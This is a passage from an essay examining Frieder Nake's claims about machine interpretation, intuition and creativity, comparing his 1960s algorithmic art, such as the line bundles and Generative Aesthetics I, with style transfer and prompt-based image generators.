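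Lean's part in this closely fits Nake's theory. The checker applies fixed rules to strings of symbols, and it would process a theorem nobody cared about in the same way. People had to decide what the symbols stood for. The committee of physicists and mathematicians who reviewed the Yang–Mills proof wrote *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, 2026). They left the validity of the formal proof to a computer and took on what they considered the hard question, whether the theorem proved was the one announced. OpenAI's formal statement was at first slightly too weak to show that the theory was Yang–Mills theory. The committee wrote stronger tests, and the proof passed them.

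People did this interpretation, in Nake's sense of the word, but that does not show that only people could. A language model can also compare a formal definition with the one in a textbook, and whether it would be interpreting anything by doing so is still the question in dispute.

Nake's remark that machines only show errors fits Lean much better than Claude. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), Alpöge guided the search from a simpler setting toward one where two ideas might work together, and he credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument. Nobody had written a program to make that suggestion. Mathematicians often use "intuition" to mean picking a promising idea before they can justify it, and by that standard Claude's contribution is at least comparable. If intuition must be experienced by a living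 creature, the episode has no bearing on it.

### What could count against Nake's claims

Nake's claim about intuition can be tested if it is read as a claim about performance. Researchers could give mathematicians and a model the same list of open conjectures, ask each to say which are true and which approach will work, and compare their guesses with later proofs. A model that guessed as well as the best mathematicians would refute the claim. Nake has not proposed such a test, and he restricts intuition to living organisms, which suggests that he would not accept the result.

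If someone simulated a whole human brain on an ordinary computer, and the simulation reasoned and talked as the original did, that would weaken the claim that humans can do more than computers can, but it would not affect Searle's point about the rainstorm. Such a simulation is a long way off.

Nake and Grabowski define interpretation as something only living things can do, so no output from a chatbot can count against the claim that computers do not interpret. Their reason for this definition, that people have bodies and an interest in staying alive, is more open to evidence. Harnad proposed to solve the grounding problem with a robot whose neural networks would connect its symbols to what its sensors picked up. If such a robot also had to find energy and repair itself, and used signs to do so, it would have a body and something close to an interest in its survival. Nake could still deny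 that it interprets anything, but he would then have to explain why it matters that people built it.

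## How AI images compare with early algorithmic art

Nake's motto for his way of working is "Think the image, don't make it." The artist describes a class of pictures exactly enough for a machine to draw them. Someone who types a prompt into an image generator also leaves the drawing to a machine. The main difference is that the algorithmic artist writes the rules the machine follows, and much of what Nake has said about newer computer images depends on this difference.

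### The bundles of straight lines

Nake used his 1965 line bundles, drawings of strokes arranged in invisible fields, to explain the motto to DAM. In each field, the program picks a point on a randomly placed short line, uses that point to position a carrier line, and attaches the strokes to the carrier. A viewer sees only the bundles and the places where they cross.

To program a drawing, Nake needed a rule for drawing any straight line. *Construction and Intuition* (Nake, 2012) gives it as P(t) = P1 + t(P2 − P1), where P1 and P2 are the end points and t runs from 0 to 1. At t = 1/2, the formula gives the midpoint. Someone with a pencil draws one line between approximate points, but a programmer needs exact coordinates and a rule that works for every pair of points. Nake calls the programmer's method "drawing by brain". He sees the art in the whole class of pictures the program can generate,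 and regards a single sheet as a sample.

After generating pictures, Nake selects which to keep, and he told DAM that he always threw a lot away. In Munk's *Frieder Nake Discusses Algorithmic Origins and True Computer Images* (2025), a reprint of an older interview, he says that for a series of 40 he generates 100 or 200 pictures and chooses by taste. He would never leave the choice to chance, because then "the wish-wash of the computer as an artist would suddenly make sense".

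### The same steps with a prompt

This comparison applies Nake's description of his method, since he does not compare it with prompting in these interviews and essays. He wrote every rule for the line bundles himself, whereas an image generator's rules come from training and the user supplies a request. Grba (2024), in *Art Notions in the Age of (Mis)anthropic AI*, describes the user as someone who defines a task and evaluates the results. The prompt "bundles of thin black lines crossing at odd angles" describes a look but doesn't specify how long a carrier is or how many lines belong to it. The model fills in such details from patterns in its training pictures.

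Both methods introduce chance through calculated random numbers. In Nake's program, each number sets a specific property, such as a position or an angle, and he chooses how the numbers are distributed. A uniform distribution makes every position equally likely, while a bell curve places most points near the middle. His *Random Polygon* uses one distribution for the horizontal coordinates and another for the vertical ones, and joins the resulting points with a single line. In a diffusion model, the random numbers form the initial noise, and none of them represents an angle or a length. The user can reuse the same noise to repeat a picture, but cannot directly vary only the angles.

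Neither Nake nor a person writing a prompt can predict the individual picture. In his 1965 drawing *weisser Kreis* ("white circle"), the lines swerve around a circle until one of them shoots out in a spike. The program had failed to calculate an ordinary path between two points, so it deviated. Nake now says that the spike defines the drawing, and he can trace it to the mathematics. A prompt doesn't specify most of the picture, so prompting becomes what Grba calls trial and error, or guesswork.

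The two methods are most alike in selection, since a prompt user also generates many pictures and keeps a few. If the computer is not the artist because a person chooses the pictures, the same is true of prompted pictures. The artist Harm van den Dorpel has partly automated this step. At DAM Projects' 2023 event *AI discussion panel "What does AI do to art?"*, he described a program with about fifty parameters from which he wanted a thousand good works. He saved twenty or thirty results he liked and about thirty he disliked, and trained a small neural network on these judgments. It then produced a thousand works that he found acceptable. The works reflected his taste, but he had not chosen them one by one, and Nake's remark about chance does not settle this case.

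### Van Gogh's style and Klee's lines

Leon Gatys, Alexander Ecker and Matthias Bethge developed the style algorithm that Smith asked Nake about in 2019. It uses a network already trained to recognize objects, whose filters respond to patterns in an image. To capture a painting's style, the algorithm measures which filters respond strongly in the same places. If F(i,k) is the response of filter i at position k, the style is a table with the entries G(i,j) = Σ F(i,k) F(j,k), summed over all positions k. Because of the sum, the table doesn't record where the patterns appear. The algorithm then adjusts the pixels of a new picture until its layout resembles a photograph's and its table resembles the painting's.

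Nake asked Smith who believes "that style can be peeled off a painting". He thinks such projects try to reduce a dead artist's working habits to computable form, and that no serious artist would copy another's style. The formula supports part of his objection, because the table records texture and color but hardly anything about where van Gogh placed things, or why. Still, the algorithm extracts something that most viewers recognize as van Gogh's. Grba uses "style" to mean this kind of nameable, repeatable look, which image generators separate from the original pictures and their makers. Nake uses the word to mean something that includes the artist's reasons.

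Nake's own *Homage to Paul Klee* took nearly the opposite approach to style transfer, which keeps the texture of an artist's strokes and takes the composition from a photograph. In the summer of 1965, Nake was leafing through a booklet of Klee's drawings, which looked so simple that he thought he must be able to program them. He decided it would be stupid to simulate the stroke of Klee's hand, because "Klee's lines are his lines", and worked on the composition instead. He was interested in how Klee massed small elements into scenes that depict nothing real yet look like depictions. He also took up Klee's maxim that art makes things visible instead of reproducing the visible.

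At Nees's first exhibition, a painter asked whether the computer could paint in his personal manner. Nees replied that it could if the painter explained how he painted. In *Information Aesthetics*, Nake (2012) calls this answer a classic. Trained models can imitate a painter without such an explanation if their training data contains enough of the painter's pictures.

### Generative Aesthetics I

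In 1969 Nake wrote that "each painter is a restricted picture generator", and that a picture-generating program is one too. He had just been working in Toronto on *Generative Aesthetics I*, his program that most resembles a modern image generator. It was meant to put Bense's information aesthetics into practice. The user set numerical limits for each color, and the program searched for a picture that met them.

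If color k has probability p, the average information per colored element is H = −Σ p log₂ p, summed over the colors. The "surprise" of a color is −log₂ p divided by H, so rare colors score higher. Its "penetration" is −p log₂ p divided by H. Within the limits, the program also had to optimize an overall aesthetic measure, m = 1/H − 1/log₂ r, where r is the number of colors. Suppose four colors have probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8. Then H is 1.75 bits, the most common color has a surprise of 0.57, the two rarest each have 1.71, and m is about 0.07. Without the limits, the program could raise m indefinitely by making the sheet almost entirely one color.

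The solution was a list of probabilities that countless pictures could fit. A second program produced one such picture by dividing the square into quadrants and distributing the colors among them so that the totals stayed the same. It repeated this inside each quadrant until it reached a single color or the smallest permitted size. A line printer output the result as symbols. Nake and some young artists turned two of the printouts into panels by gluing on colored cardboard. His mother threw one panel away, and a museum in Mönchengladbach has the other.

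The program was a statistical generator, since it computed a probability distribution and produced pictures from it, but it learned nothing from existing pictures. Nake prescribed the measures, which covered only how often each color occurs. Shuffling the colored squares of a finished panel would leave every measure unchanged, so the measures could not be used to distinguish a good composition from a bad one. Nake says the project taught him a lot about the hopes of numerical aesthetics, and that he "gave up believing in them". In *Construction and Intuition* he is less certain, because he had run too few experiments and had not designed them systematically.

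In *The Age of the Fake*, Nadin, a theorist who also made computer graphics in the 1960s, traces today's text-to-image systems back to Bense's generative aesthetics. He argues that Bense and his followers, including Nake, gave up meaning for measurement. The criticism fits *Generative Aesthetics I*, though that program did not take its data from existing art. It fits Nake's later views less well, since he wrote in 2012 that the theory's model of communication suited telephone lines and had no relevance to human communication.

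Nadin also claims that algorithmic computation will never result in art. He concludes from Turing's proof that a machine cannot determine whether a mathematical proof is right. This is a mistake, because a computer can check a finished formal proof, as Lean does. No algorithm can decide, for every statement, whether a proof exists, but painters can't do that either, so this limit does not show that a program cannot make good pictures.

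### Whether prompting is algorithmic art

Nake himself provides some of the best support for counting prompts as algorithmic art. In *Paragraphs on Computer Art, Past and Present*, Nake (2010) calls computer art "a brother of conceptual art", and conceptual art puts the concept above the material. A prompt is a concept in words, and the model carries it out. In *Behind the Canvas*, Nake (2008) compares the first artist-programmers with Marcel Duchamp, who exhibited a shop-bought urinal, because they and Duchamp voluntarily gave up some control. A prompt user gives up more control, but that could be a difference of degree.

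At the DAM Projects panel, the art scholar Pamela Scorzin defended AI art as "co-creativity" in a network of people and tools that still needs a person who wants to achieve something. She called prompting a digital ekphrasis. Ekphrasis means describing pictures in words, and prompt users reverse it by finding words for pictures they imagine. The gallery's founder, Wolf Lieser, doubted that most users have a specific picture in mind. In response, Scorzin cited the artist Boris Eldagsen, who works on his prompts for a very long time and in many steps. The media theorist Lev Manovich, whom Grba cites, goes further and compares generative AI with the adoption of linear perspective and the invention of photography.

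Van den Dorpel found prompting uninteresting. He said the models have millions of pictures of pandas and millions of skateboards, so now people get a panda on a skateboard. When he writes his own software, he makes many small decisions, some without noticing, and another artist who programmed the same concept would get different pictures. The media scholar Tilman Baumgärtel compared Midjourney's output to paper made from pulped waste, and objected that companies had taken the source images without permission. Scorzin replied that art students also learn by repeating other people's work, and that hip-hop made something new out of samples. With this she answered the claim that reuse prevents originality, but not the question of who profits.

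Nake agrees with van den Dorpel that the artist should write the program. He told Munk that artists who use a computer "must write a program", and told Amerika that nobody had ever given him a line of code. Yet he calls Vera Molnar a pioneer of algorithmic art "without a doubt", even though he said she always had someone else write her programs. So even he cannot consider it strictly necessary for artists to write the code themselves. Molnar's programmers did write explicit rules, however, which an artist can have changed one at a time. By that standard, someone who asks a chatbot for a line-drawing program, then reads and alters it, comes closer to algorithmic art than someone who asks an image generator for the finished drawing.

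In 2024 Nake complained to Bauman that many of his students no longer know how to program. He said they search the internet and combine what they find into something that surprises them. He also suspects that trivial software is behind some complex gallery works, but this criticism fits less well with his own history. Nees described the basic figure of his 1965 polygon drawings in six lines of German, and Nake notes that the single line of *Random Polygon* looks like a composition. Part of the appeal of early algorithmic art was that simple rules could produce complex results. Nake's criticism is stronger if it concerns artists who do not know the rules behind their pictures.

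Nake now also requires the computer to be running while people look at the work. *Colour Grid* (2025) generates its picture continuously on a screen, and when it is switched back on after a night off, it produces a different picture of the same kind. A visitor asked whether it might turn a single color in 50 billion years, and Nake answered, "Perhaps even in 1000 years." He regards the still images of the twentieth century, including his own, as the prehistory of algorithmic art. Requiring a running computer excludes both prompted still pictures and the 1965 drawings, but an image generator that produced new pictures all day in a gallery would qualify.

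### Creativity and the computer

Nake thinks it is not worth asking whether a computer can be an artist, but he has given reasons for answering no. In *Construction and Intuition* he grants Harold Cohen's drawing program AARON only a "pseudo-creativity", because it cannot leave the limits of its rules. Cohen could have added rules that change other rules, and further rules that change those, but Nake says the series would always end somewhere, whereas people "can always cross borders". The argument would also apply to an image generator, since developers fix the procedure that changes its weights. But Nake does not show that people have no comparable limits. He also argues that programs have no bodies, purposes or interests, and he denies that they interpret for the same reason.

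Cohen kept a list of things computers can't do, and over the years he had to remove items from it. Nake accepts that computers come to do such things, but he credits each success to people who invented a computable activity to replace one that was not computable. No such success could therefore change his mind about who is creative.

Nake separates creativity from the question of what counts as art. He writes that people make objects, and society judges some of them to be art after they appear in public. On this account, an image generated from a prompt could become art without the computer being an artist. *Théâtre d'Opéra Spatial*, an AI-generated image, won a prize at the Colorado State Fair in August 2022, though one prize at a fair is slight evidence of lasting acceptance.

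### The 1971 essay and the algorithmic revolution

In *There should be no Computer Art*, Nake (1971) criticizes the art market but does not call for artists to give up computers. He thought dealers decided what sold and presented a new fashion every year. He saw computer art as the latest of these fashions, with promoters who used the mystique of the big machine to frighten artists and impress the public. He also admitted that computers had added new methods but no new kinds of results to art. He attributed this view to critics such as Jonathan Benthall, who had written in Studio International (1970) that the rigor of one of Nake's papers was "tragic in its misdirectedness".

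Nake wanted computers to serve content that mattered to most people, such as a film about the distribution of wealth. He also proposed research into how computers distance artists from their products, and a rigorous description of the signs that individual artists and styles use. The second proposal is in some tension with his later remark about peeling style off a painting. He wanted to study these repertoires of signs rather than imitate them, but style transfer also computes a numerical description of a style.

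Nadin dismisses the essay as ideology, though he admires Nake's work and says he persuaded the Kunsthalle Bremen to exhibit it. The essay is openly political, and Nake offers no evidence for his claims about dealers. But his question about whose interests the pictures serve applies to image generators, which companies train on other people's work and sell by subscription.

Nake has since broadened the argument. He told Smith that the essence of the "Algorithmic Revolution" is that society transforms all its processes into computable form. In *Machines, Programs, and Aesthetics*, Nake (2018) calls it the greatest cultural revolution of our times. If he is right, debating whether the computer is an artist diverts attention from a change that affects everyone. Baumgärtel made a related point at the panel, saying that the power and the politics lie behind the surface of the software. A teacher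 in the audience reported that few art students want to look behind it, and feared that many will pay for tools they do not understand.

At the 2025 opening, Nake worried that his pictures might make the algorithm look harmless, saying they may be "somewhat conciliatory towards the algorithm because they're art". He asked his listeners to stay critical and draw boundaries anyway.
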